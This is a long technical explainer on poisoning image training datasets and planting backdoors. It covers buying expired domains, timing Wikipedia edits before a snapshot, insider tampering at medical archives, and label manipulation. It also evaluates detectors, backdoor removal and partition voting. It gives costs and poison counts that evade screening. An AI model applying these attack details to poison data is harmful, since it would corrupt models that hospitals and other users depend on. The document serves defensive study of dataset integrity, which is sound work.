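An attacker could therefore control about 40,000 images in LAION-400M for $60. The same sum buys at least 330 images in Conceptual Captions, slightly more than the 300 that Carlini and Terzis used to plant a backdoor that worked half the time. FaceScrub is older, so more of its domains have lapsed, and $1,000 buys a larger share of it but fewer images.

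Someone who buys a domain can change the pictures on it but not the captions in the dataset, which the attacker in Carlini and Terzis's experiment also wrote. The buyer therefore has to find links whose existing captions mention the target class and replace the pictures. Carlini and colleagues tested this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures, all on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total, and trained one model. The attack made the model misclassify chosen pictures 60% of the time. Each attack targeted one particular picture, so the test does not show how many replaced pictures would plant a backdoor with a trigger.

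A new picture also reaches only people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domain. To see whether people were still downloading the datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each one and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of a picture. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

### What the maintainers changed

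Carlini and colleagues proposed cryptographic hashes as a remedy. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so if anyone alters the file, its hash no longer matches the original. The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, added hashes of their images after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most popular download program.

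Checking hashes discards many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million originals in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Websites had resized, re-encoded or otherwise changed the rest. Requiring matching hashes therefore loses two-thirds of the dataset, which is a strong reason to leave the option off. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more pictures, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match one.

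Hashes also do nothing unless someone checks them. FaceScrub and another face dataset, PubFig, already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one could verify them. Three large datasets published later in 2023 had no hashes. Carlini and colleagues did not measure how many people turned on the new option, so downloads in 2026 are not necessarily safe. The $60 is a 2023 price, and domains have continued to expire since.

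### Editing just before a copy is made

Some datasets come from copies of a site that anyone can edit. Wikipedia publishes such copies on a schedule, and people who train models use them instead of the live site. The copying software visits articles in numerical order and takes nearly a day, so an attacker can work out from the previous copy when it will reach a given article. Carlini and colleagues usually predicted this to within about half an hour. An edit made shortly before that moment stays in the copy even if a moderator soon removes it from the live site.

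An analysis of 18 months of editing history, which involved making no actual edits, estimated that at least 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would survive until the copy was made. The estimate ignores bans and limits on rapid editing. Holding each copy back for a day and then applying moderators' corrections would help, because moderators revert about 90% of bad edits within a day but only half within five minutes.

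This result is about text. Its closest equivalent for image archives is a public map that supplies the labels, discussed below.

### The instrument and the contributor

Most curated archives store the images themselves, so an attacker cannot replace the images by buying a domain. The attacker has to alter an image before the archive receives it, or alter a copy afterwards.

Few people have the chance to tamper with satellite images directly. The public cannot submit scenes to the Sentinel programme, so an outsider would have to mark the ground where the satellite would capture it. Someone inside the operator's processing centre could in principle alter every scene.

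Many more people handle hospital images. Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, pathology staff, records staff, data analysts and research coordinators as insiders whose ordinary work gives them access to training data. A technician who scans slides could alter pixels but may have no control over the diagnosis. A research coordinator who assembles the image files and the spreadsheet of diagnoses could change both the images and the diagnoses.

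One institution could supply far more than the few hundred poisoned images used in many experiments, though they might come from only a handful of patients. The Cancer Imaging Archive, a public US repository of scans and tissue slides, held about 220,000 pathology images from 7,000 patients in 45 collections in 2023, according to Rutherford (2023). That is an average of 4,900 images and about 160 patients per collection. Its radiology images averaged over 1,100 per patient, because each slice of a scan counts as an image.

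### What a repository checks

Repositories differ greatly in what they check. The Cancer Imaging Archive has one of the more thorough published procedures:

1. A research institution proposes a dataset. A group of government cancer-imaging experts meets monthly to decide whether researchers would find it useful.
2. The institution signs a contract. Under The Cancer Imaging Archive's *Data Submission Agreement* (2022), it is responsible for damage caused by its employees' negligence or wilful misconduct.
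3. Staff at the institution export the images from the hospital's system and run software that removes patients' details.
4. They send the encrypted files to the archive, which keeps them in quarantine.
5. Curators look at the slides for visible patient details, poor scans, and labels that do not match the file names. They also inspect every radiology image for patient details printed in the picture.
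6. The archive publishes the dataset.

An anonymous outsider would struggle to get through the first two steps, but an employee of an accepted institution could bypass them and alter the images before step 3. Encryption would then protect the altered files on their way to the archive.

People do look at these images, but mainly to protect privacy. A curator looking for printed names might still notice a crude trigger, such as a bright square in a corner. But as Jin and colleagues pointed out, medical images often contain marks of this kind, and a curator has no privacy reason to remove one that identifies nobody. Small triggers are also hard to see when the whole slide is on screen. Fitting a slide 100,000 pixels across onto a screen 2,000 pixels across shrinks it fifty times, so a 10-pixel patch would be a fifth of a screen pixel wide.

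Privacy rules also make tampering harder to investigate. The archive never receives the patients' original identifiers, and contributors in the European Economic Area and the UK must destroy any record that links the published images to patients. After that, nobody can easily compare a suspicious image with the hospital's original. But the archive does keep most information about the scanner, including its serial number, which could help a curator who finds one altered scan look for others from the same machine.

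The BioImage Archive, a European repository for microscopy and other biological images, leaves much more to the contributor. It has limited editorial control and runs some integrity checks, but its policy makes the submitting author responsible for quality and accuracy. FAIR Cookbook's *bioimage-deposition* explains that an account is free and requires only a valid email address. Submitted data should support a publication or have value beyond a single experiment. Upload limits would hardly constrain an attacker, because even the simplest method accepts up to 50 GB, enough for over 300,000 uncompressed colour tiles of 224 by 224 pixels.

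Even if an attacker gets files into a repository, they do no harm until someone trains on them. Hartley (2024) counted 628 datasets in the BioImage Archive in May 2024, with about 20 new submissions a month, 15% of them related to AI. An attacker would need to make a new dataset attractive, perhaps by publishing a paper about it, whereas the buyer of an old web domain takes over pictures that people already download.

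If people adopt the attacker's dataset, the attacker controls every image and label in it. They can set the poison count and the class poisoning rate as they like, so the minimum number of poisoned images needed hardly matters.

### Who sets the labels

Independent labelling would prevent many attacks that rely on mislabelled images, but archives often take labels from the people who supply the images. The Cancer Imaging Archive strongly prefers proposals that come with supporting data such as training labels or tumour outlines. The BioImage Archive lets one account submit images and annotations together. Both policies make sense for research because the people who made the images usually know most about them, but they also let one dishonest contributor control both the images and the labels.

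The BioImage Archive also accepts annotations for images it already holds. Someone who never had access to the original images could therefore publish false labels for them, but these would affect only users who choose that set of labels.

Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, then at Germany's federal office for information security, recommend in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) that developers check the reliability of the staff who label their data, examine automatic labelling programs, and review random samples of labels made automatically or by outside firms. Using a labelling firm concentrates the risk because one firm may process the whole dataset. A firm that can edit only the labels is limited to something like the clean-image attack described earlier, but one that also crops, cleans or converts the images can add a trigger.

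Public maps are another possible source of false labels. BigEarthNet, for example, takes its labels from a land-cover database, so errors in the database can become errors in the labels. If a dataset's labels came from a map that anyone can edit, an attacker could change the map shortly before the dataset's makers copied it, much as in the Wikipedia attack. This is an inference, as Carlini and colleagues did not study maps.

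Such an attack would need many edits. A EuroSAT tile covers 640 by 640 metres, so changing the main land cover on 300 tiles of that size would falsify about 120 square kilometres of map, which other map editors might well notice. In a dataset that gives each tile several labels, a small false patch of farmland on each tile might be enough. But an attacker who only edits the map can't change the pixels, so they would still need a trigger that the satellite images already contain.

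### From the released copy to the user

Once a repository has published a dataset, hashes and digital signatures can show whether a copy has changed. Unlike a hash, a signature also ties the file to whoever holds a secret key.

The Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem (2023), which distributes Sentinel data, describes a service that keeps a signed history of each product so that users can detect alterations. Producers and archives add records to this history, and users check their files against it, according to the European Space Agency's technical specification, *Traceability Service ICD* (2024). Commercial operators offer similar checks. Satellogic has signed every delivery since September 2025 (*Digital Signature of Aleph Deliverables*), and Capella Space provides hashes with each order (*Digital signature digest file*).

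These checks have gaps. Capella's hashes come in the same download as the images, so someone who could replace an image on the server might be able to replace its hash too. A signature shows who a file came from only if the user knows whose key made it. The instructions for *trace cli*, a program that creates and checks records for Copernicus products, explain how to make a self-signed certificate, which is a digital identity document that nobody else has vouched for. A valid signature made with one does not prove that a file came from the satellite operator.

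The protection also ends when someone cuts the scenes into tiles for a benchmark, because the tiles are new files that the original signature doesn't cover. The person cutting them has a copy of every scene and could alter any or all of the tiles. The benchmark's makers can publish new hashes, but these only show that users have the tiles the makers released. Satellite data allows a better check than most medical images do, because anyone who knows a tile's source scene and its position there can cut it again from a signed copy and compare the two.

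Revising a dataset can have a similar effect to changing links on the web. Authors can correct and update their datasets in the BioImage Archive without changing the identifying number, so two users who cite the same number could have trained on different files. Only the author or someone with access to the author's account could make the change, and that is a much smaller group than the potential buyers of a domain.

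The US government's Imaging Data Commons, which republishes cancer images in the cloud, keeps old versions of each image series alongside new ones, according to the Registry of Open Data on AWS's *National Cancer Institute Imaging Data Commons (IDC) Collections*. In May 2026, Imaging Data Commons' *ImagingDataCommons/idc-index-data* added hashes for the index tables that list its available images. Users can check that their copy of the list is genuine, but the hashes don't protect the images themselves.

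### Safeguards that fail together

The next table compares people who might try to poison a collection, assuming each acts alone and has only the access described.

| Attacker | Controls pixels | Controls labels | What could stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer of an expired web domain | Yes | No | Hashes made before the purchase |
| Scanner technician | Yes | No | Comparison with a new scan |
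| Labelling firm with no access to pixels | No | Yes | A second, unrelated labeller |
| Editor of a public map | No | Yes | Review of map edits before copying |
| Contributor who supplies images and labels | Yes | Yes | New labels and new scans from someone else |
| Builder of a benchmark | Yes | Yes | Rebuilding it from the original images |
| Someone who alters a downloaded copy | Yes | Yes | The publisher's hashes or signatures |

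Hashes would stop only attackers who act after the hash exists. They don't stop a dishonest contributor, because the repository calculates them from the files it receives. Berghoff and colleagues make the same point about trusted sources, writing that cryptography can protect a dataset in transit but cannot show that nobody tampered with the data earlier. Using a trusted source and checking the hash therefore doesn't protect against an insider at that source.

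Independent labelling would force the technician to use a clean-label attack, which with an ordinary patch needed many times more images in Turner and colleagues' experiments. But label review adds little protection if the reviewer depends on the party under suspicion. If each reviewer overlooks one wrong label in five, 60 of 300 mislabelled images would get past one reviewer, and about 12 would get past two who make their mistakes independently. If both reviewers work for the firm that planted the errors, all 300 could get through.

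Separate repositories do not always provide separate checks. Imaging Data Commons, for example, accepts data from which The Cancer Imaging Archive has already removed patient details. When the same scan appears in both, the two copies come from one contributor and may have been inspected only once, so the second copy is not independent confirmation of the first.

Having many contributors helps less than it seems to. If an attacker needs a fixed share of a class, as in Saha and colleagues' attack on unlabelled data, more contributors make each one's share smaller and the attack harder. But if a few hundred images are enough however large the collection is, one contributor among a hundred may still be able to supply them. Each additional institution also brings more employees who could try. When several laboratories contribute images of the same tissue, a curator can protect the collection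 by comparing them, provided that no single person prepares all the files before the comparison.

### Confirmed cases and demonstrations

Criminals already use some of these techniques for other purposes. Carlini and colleagues cite cases in which attackers bought expired domains to spread malware or take over email addresses, and people routinely vandalise Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues mention no confirmed poisoning of a web-scale dataset. They measured how exposed the datasets were and ran a test on a private copy.

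Carlini and colleagues also searched for signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning. They looked for domains that had changed owners and whose pictures had changed since the dataset's release. They checked every domain that hosted more than ten images in Conceptual Captions and found one that met both criteria. It belonged to a domain-name speculator and served an advertisement in place of every picture.

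LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had saved the original files. By August 2022, 183 million of its images across 4.2 million domains had changed. Carlini and colleagues inspected a sample of a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious, but they could have missed a small attack on the others.

Abtahi and colleagues state that their scenarios for medical archives are projections, not documented incidents. Their estimate that hospitals would often take 6 to 12 months to notice an attack is one of these projections. The attacks on satellite and tissue images described earlier were laboratory demonstrations in which the researchers poisoned their own copies of the data.

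The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that archives are safe. A domain purchase leaves a public record, but an employee who alters a scanned slide before submitting it leaves none, and the altered version may be the only one that anyone outside the hospital sees. The attack would not be apparent from the finished model either. To confirm a suspicion, an investigator would need an earlier copy of the image or the glass slide to scan again. Finding either may be impossible if the contributor has destroyed the record of which patient the image came from.

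## How screening changes the number of images needed

Most of the counts so far assume that every poisoned image stays in the training set and that nobody tests the finished model for a backdoor. Suppose a backdoor needs *m* poisoned images in training, and a screen removes a share *d* of whatever the attacker inserts. The attacker then has to insert

*m* / (1 − *d*)

images. A screen that removes 90% raises a requirement of 100 images to 1,000. A larger poisoned group is usually easier to notice, though, so screening can set a ceiling as well as raise the floor. If the ceiling drops below the floor, no number of poisoned images will do.

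### Too few and too many

*Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) measured both the lower and upper limits on how much an attacker should poison. An attacker who "under-poisons" plants a backdoor that the owner can easily remove, while one who "over-poisons" plants a backdoor that resists removal but is easier to detect. In these experiments, the owner has a small set of trusted images and tests the finished model rather than the dataset.

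To detect a backdoor, the owner repairs a copy of the model, using a method described below. A program then searches for a pattern that pushes images into one class in the original model but not in the repaired copy. The table gives the detector's AUROC for a small patch trigger. AUROC is the chance that a backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

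| Dataset | Labels | Poisoned images | Attack success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | False | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | False | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | Correct | 750 | 60% | 0.81 |
| ImageNet | False | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | False | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

On ImageNet, the attack was either ineffective or easy to detect at these two counts. On CIFAR-10, however, five images planted a fairly effective backdoor, and the detector could hardly distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. Detection stopped improving once attack success approached 100%, so an attacker who had already inserted 20 images could add more with little extra risk from this detector.

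Five images is far fewer than Zhu and colleagues needed on CIFAR-10. The networks and training settings differed, so how detection rises with the number of poisoned images is probably a better guide than the exact counts. The ImageNet figures come from only a few models, which Lukas and Kerschbaum poisoned by fine-tuning clean networks.

### How detectors look for a poisoned group

A curator can also search the dataset for the poisoned images. Two standard methods begin by training a network on the whole suspect dataset and recording each image's representation in one of its later layers. They then examine one class at a time. The method called spectral signatures works like this:

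1. Average the representations of all images with the same label, and subtract this average from each one.
2. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
3. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores.

Activation clustering uses the same representations differently:

1. Compress each representation to about ten numbers.
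2. Divide the class into two clusters, each as compact as possible.
3. If one cluster is much smaller than the other, treat its images as poisoned.

Both methods need the poisoned images to form a distinct group. Suppose they make up a share *c* of the class (its class poisoning rate), and their representations lie at a distance *D* from those of the clean images. The gap between the groups then adds

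*c*(1 − *c*)*D*²

to the variance of the class in that direction. For spectral signatures, this has to exceed the largest variance among the clean images, or the method will pick a direction that has nothing to do with the trigger. If *c* is 10%, *D* must be more than 3.3 times the clean images' standard deviation in their most variable direction. If *c* is 1%, it must be about ten times.

Activation clustering has a similar weakness. Suppose a "forest" class is half conifer tiles and half broadleaf tiles, with a distance *d* between the two kinds. Dividing the class by tree type accounts for a variance of *d*²/4. Separating out the poisoned images accounts for more only if *D* exceeds 1.7*d* when *c* is 10%, or 5*d* when *c* is 1%. Both methods therefore work less well when the poisoned group is small or the class is varied.

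The methods can also fail when a large share of the class is poisoned. Along the line between the groups, poisoned images lie (1 − *c*)*D* from the average and clean ones lie *cD* from it. When half the class carries the trigger (*c* = 1/2), these distances are equal, so the spectral score cannot separate the groups, and clustering cannot flag the smaller group because both are the same size.

### A combined detector for medical images

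In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested both methods and a combined score on CIFAR-10 and PneumoniaMNIST, which has 4,708 small chest X-rays for training. The attacker added a bright 3-by-3-pixel square to some images and changed their labels, for example from "pneumonia" to "normal". The table gives averages over five runs.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Class poisoning rate | Attack success | Found by clustering | Spectral AUROC | Combined AUROC |
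|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PneumoniaMNIST | 47 | 4% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 235 | 16% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 471 | 28% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 50% | 97.2% | 0% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Just 47 mislabelled X-rays, 1% of the dataset, were enough to plant an almost perfect backdoor, but clustering then found nearly all of them. An attacker facing this screen would have to insert far more X-rays or disguise them better.

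Both methods failed with 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The clustering program flags a cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class, and poisoned images made up half of the target class. Tamang suggests this rule as the reason the clustering method failed. Tamang does not explain the spectral method's failure, but the equal distances described above are a likely cause. These failures would not help the attacker much, because anyone who checked the labels would find half of the class mislabeled.

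Clustering never raised a false alarm on unpoisoned X-rays. It flagged 1,731 of 50,000 unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images in one run, 1,499 in another, and none in the other three.

Combining spectral signatures with clustering worked better than spectral signatures alone, but Tamang did not show that it worked better than clustering alone. In one run, clustering found all 235 poisoned X-rays with no false alarms, while a rule that required both methods to agree found only 145. The study tested one visible patch with false labels, so it is weak evidence about attacks that use faint triggers, correct labels or very small groups of poisoned images.

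### Detectors that interfere with training

In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tried to use the lowest effective poisoning rate for each of eleven attacks. On CIFAR-10, activation clustering detected every poisoned image when the trigger was a plain patch, but none in six of the other attacks. Spectral signatures detected between 1% and 100% of the poisoned images, depending on the attack. The attacks that were hardest to detect also put the trigger on some images that keep their correct labels. This weakens the link between the trigger and the target class, so the representations of poisoned images stay closer to those of clean ones, but the attacker has to alter more images.

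Qi and colleagues propose a detector called confusion training, which needs a small set of clean images:

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset as usual.
2. Continue training on the same dataset, but mix in the clean images with random wrong labels that change at every step. Give these images much more weight than the others.
3. The network loses the ordinary link between content and label. It keeps the link between trigger and target class, because no clean image contains the trigger.
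4. Flag the images that the network still assigns to their given labels.

With 2,000 clean images, this method found at least 94% of the poisoned images in every attack on CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic signs, and it wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of clean images. With only 250, it found 84% to 100% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged up to 21% of clean ones. An archive of common land covers could still be useful after losing a fifth of its clean images, but a collection of rare cells might not be.

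Even a screen with a high detection rate may leave enough poisoned images to plant a backdoor. When the attacker blended a pattern over images of traffic signs, spectral signatures detected 94% of the poisoned images, but the attack still succeeded 73% of the time against a network retrained on the remaining images. Clustering detected 96%, and the success rate after retraining was 72%. Confusion training detected all of them and reduced the rate to 1%. A curator therefore needs to estimate the number of poisoned images a screen would miss as well as the share it would catch.

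### Rare cells and rare land covers

Curated archives often have far more images of some classes than others. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, tested an attack that adds a trigger to images from rare classes and relabels them as the most common class. In a hospital, such a backdoor might make a model classify rare cancer cells as normal.

The attack became more effective as the class sizes became more unequal, even with the same number of poisoned images. Shrinking the rare classes also shrinks the dataset and so raises the poisoning rate, but Lin and colleagues found the same pattern at a fixed rate. Their explanation is that a network trained on unequal classes already favours the common class. In one version of the test on handwritten digits, the attacker used only 18 poisoned images.

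Detection became harder at the same time. The next table shows results for a patch attack on CIFAR-10, with the largest class either 2 or 100 times the size of the smallest. RPP is the method Lin and colleagues developed.

| Method | Found at 2:1 | False alarms at 2:1 | Found at 100:1 | False alarms at 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 56% | 1% | 30% | 5% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 16% | 39% | 0.4% |
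| Confusion training | 75% | 13% | 0% | 14% |
| RPP | 97% | 3% | 100% | 9% |

RPP tests each image separately by adding random noise to it and measuring how much the model's predicted probabilities change. A trigger usually keeps pushing the model towards the target class despite the noise, so a very small change is suspicious. Images whose change falls below a threshold are flagged. The curator sets this threshold using about 100 clean images, so that roughly 5% of them would be flagged.

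On the other nine attacks, RPP found 52% to 80% of the poisoned images at 100:1 and wrongly flagged 3% to 25% of the clean ones. In theory, the expected false-alarm rate with these settings is at most about 6%. The measured rates were often higher, perhaps because the images used to set the threshold did not match the screened data closely enough. Lin and colleagues did not adjust the older methods for unequal classes, which may partly explain why those methods did so badly.

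The paper calls RPP "certified" because it proves that the method will catch a triggered image if the trigger is large enough compared with the noise and the noise reduces the model's confidence in the target class. The proof does not establish how many poisoned images the dataset can tolerate.

An attacker who knows about RPP can use a weaker trigger, but in these tests had to poison 10% of CIFAR-10 to keep attack success above 90%. RPP still found 71% of the poisoned images at a class imbalance of 100:1, but only 47% at 200:1. In BigEarthNet's first version, the most common label appears over 600 times as often as the least common, a much greater imbalance than any tested here. Lin and colleagues also did not try the reverse attack, which makes the model classify a common land cover as a rare one. Clustering might detect that attack more easily, because the class poisoning rate would be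 higher.

### Removing the backdoor after training

An owner can also try to remove a backdoor without finding the poisoned images. Truong and colleagues trained poisoned networks for a few more passes on clean images. On flower photographs with a black square as the trigger, this reduced attack success from 75% to 8% in one network and from 65% to 18% in another, with little change in clean accuracy. It did not always remove backdoors triggered by strong patterns that covered the whole image, but a person could easily see those patterns.

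The clean set was a quarter the size of the poisoned one, which gave about 650 flower photographs and 7,600 CIFAR-10 images for training. Lukas and Kerschbaum tested repair with fewer trusted images and stronger attacks. After ordinary further training with 500 trusted CIFAR-10 images, the altered-image attack of Turner and colleagues still succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 13% when the owner had 2,500.

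Their own repair method continues training with three aims:

- Keep the model accurate on the trusted images.
- Keep its weights close to the original ones.
- Make its representations of the trusted images as different as possible from the original model's.

The third aim is to disrupt links that are not needed to classify the trusted images, including the link between the trigger and the target class. With 500 trusted images, the method reduced the success rates of six attacks on CIFAR-10 to 4% or less, while clean accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, the method required about 31,000 trusted images, or 2.5% of the dataset.

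On CIFAR-10, inserting more poisoned images only slightly increased the accuracy lost during repair. Removing a backdoor planted with a patch on 10 images lowered clean accuracy by about 1 percentage point, compared with nearly 2 points for a patch on 2,000 images. Lukas and Kerschbaum then designed an attack that resists repair better. Each poisoned image carries one of eight small triggers, and the attacker shows several of them together at test time. With 1,000 poisoned images, the attack still succeeded at least 35% of the time after repair with 2,500 trusted images. But the backdoor was easy to detect, and they found no data-poisoning attack that was hard both to detect and to remove.

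Larger pretrained models were harder to repair. With trusted images equal to 1% of the training set, the method could not remove most backdoors from a CLIP model without lowering its accuracy by more than 2 points, although the detector reliably recognised backdoored CLIP models.

### Screening images without labels

Spectral signatures and activation clustering examine one labelled class at a time, so they cannot run in the same way on an archive without labels. Qian, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking*, developed a method called PoisonCAM that requires neither labels nor trusted images:

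1. Train a network on the suspect archive and group its representations into clusters.
2. Cover random parts of each image. If covering one area moves the image to another cluster, that area may contain a trigger.
3. Paste the suspicious area onto other images and count how many of them change cluster.
4. Use the most suspicious images to train a classifier that finds the rest, and remove everything it flags.

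In tests with about 650 poisoned images in ImageNet-100, the screening method PoisonCAM cut the average success rate of Saha and colleagues' attack from 39% to 0.7%, with no loss of clean accuracy. An older method, PatchSearch, cut it to 4.8% but removed many more clean images. In one comparison, about 5% of the images PatchSearch flagged were poisoned, compared with 49% for PoisonCAM.

PoisonCAM assumes that the trigger is a small patch that a mask can cover. It may miss a pattern spread over the whole image, like the one in CTRL, because the pattern would remain visible around the mask. Qian and colleagues did not test such patterns. Faint patterns of this kind are therefore probably harder for curators of unlabelled archives to screen out.

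### Voting with a guarantee

Unlike these screens, voting among models can guarantee that a given number of poisoned images will fail. Lukas and Kerschbaum cite one such method, deep partition aggregation. The owner divides the dataset into separate parts using a fixed rule, such as one based on file names, trains one model on each part, and lets the models vote on every new image. One poisoned image affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

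Suppose the leading class receives *a* votes and the runner-up *b*. Each changed vote can narrow the gap by two, so the answer is safe as long as

number of poisoned images < (*a* − *b*) / 2

For example, suppose an owner divides 20,000 satellite tiles into 100 parts of 200 and trains a model on each part. When the models classify an image of a factory with a trigger, 70 vote "industrial", 20 vote "forest" and 10 vote for other classes. "Industrial" leads "forest" by 50 votes, so no 24 poisoned tiles could have changed the result, whatever their trigger or labels.

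The guarantee does not cover 100 poisoned tiles, because every part could contain one. Covering them would take at least 201 parts, even if every model voted the same way. Each model would then learn from about 100 tiles, or ten per class, and would probably be inaccurate. The guarantee is based on the worst case, in which a single poisoned tile can control a model completely.

A curated archive can improve on this by keeping all the tiles from one slide or scene in the same part. The earlier collection of 50 slides with 400 tiles each could be divided into 25 parts of two slides. If the vote is then 18 to 5, with two votes for other classes, poisoning six slides, or 2,400 tiles, cannot change the result. But each model would be trained on only two slides, which may not include every class. Someone who scrapes the web could group images by domain, but an attacker can buy many expired domains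 cheaply.

### What curators can do that scrapers cannot

Several of these defences require clean images, and a random sample of the suspect dataset may not be clean. If 0.5% of the collection carries a trigger, 500 images drawn at random to serve as the trusted set will include two or three poisoned ones on average. A hospital can get clean images by scanning new slides under supervision, and a satellite archive can cut new tiles from signed scenes. Assembling a trusted set that represents everything on the web is much harder.

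Records of where each image came from also make weak detectors more useful. Suppose a detector finds 95% of poisoned tiles and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In the 20,000-tile collection with 100 poisoned tiles, it flags 95 poisoned tiles and about 995 clean ones, so most of its alarms are false. But if all the poisoned tiles come from one slide, that slide has about 110 flagged tiles, while the others have about 20 each. If the attacker poisoned two tiles on every slide, the count would rise only from about 20 to 22 per slide, and no slide would stand out. Unusual staining could also cause many false alarms on one slide, so the curator would still have to inspect any slide that stands out.

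Finally, a curator can look at a sample. A random review of 5% of the collection covers 1,000 tiles. Each of the 100 poisoned tiles has a 95% chance of being left out, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

If 0.5% of the images in a curated dataset are poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 includes five poisoned images on average. Viewing 1,000 images is much less effective for a web-scraped dataset of 400 million with a poisoning rate of 0.01%. That dataset contains 40,000 poisoned images, but the chance that the sample includes even one is about 10%.

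A reviewer may see a poisoned tile without recognising it. A factory labelled "forest" is an obvious error, but a real forest with a faint overlay may look normal to every reviewer. If 5% of the tiles are poisoned and a reviewer checks a random sample of 100, recognising a share *r* of the poisoned tiles in it, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − (1 − 0.05*r*)¹⁰⁰.

| Share of poisoned tiles the reviewer recognises | Chance of catching at least one of 100 | Poison count at which that chance reaches 50% |
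|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.4% | 14 |
| 20% | 63% | 69 |
| 2% | 10% | about 690 |

Suppose the backdoor needs 100 poisoned tiles, and the attacker will accept at most a 50% chance of discovery. With a crude trigger or obviously false labels, the attacker can insert only about 13 tiles, which is too few to plant the backdoor. With a trigger that reviewers recognise 2% of the time, the attacker can insert nearly 700. The fainter trigger may also require more tiles, but it would have to require about seven times as many before the attack became too risky.

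The reviewer should draw tiles from the whole collection instead of checking a few slides completely. If all the poisoned tiles come from one slide, a review of every tile on 3 of the 50 slides has only a 6% chance of including any of them.
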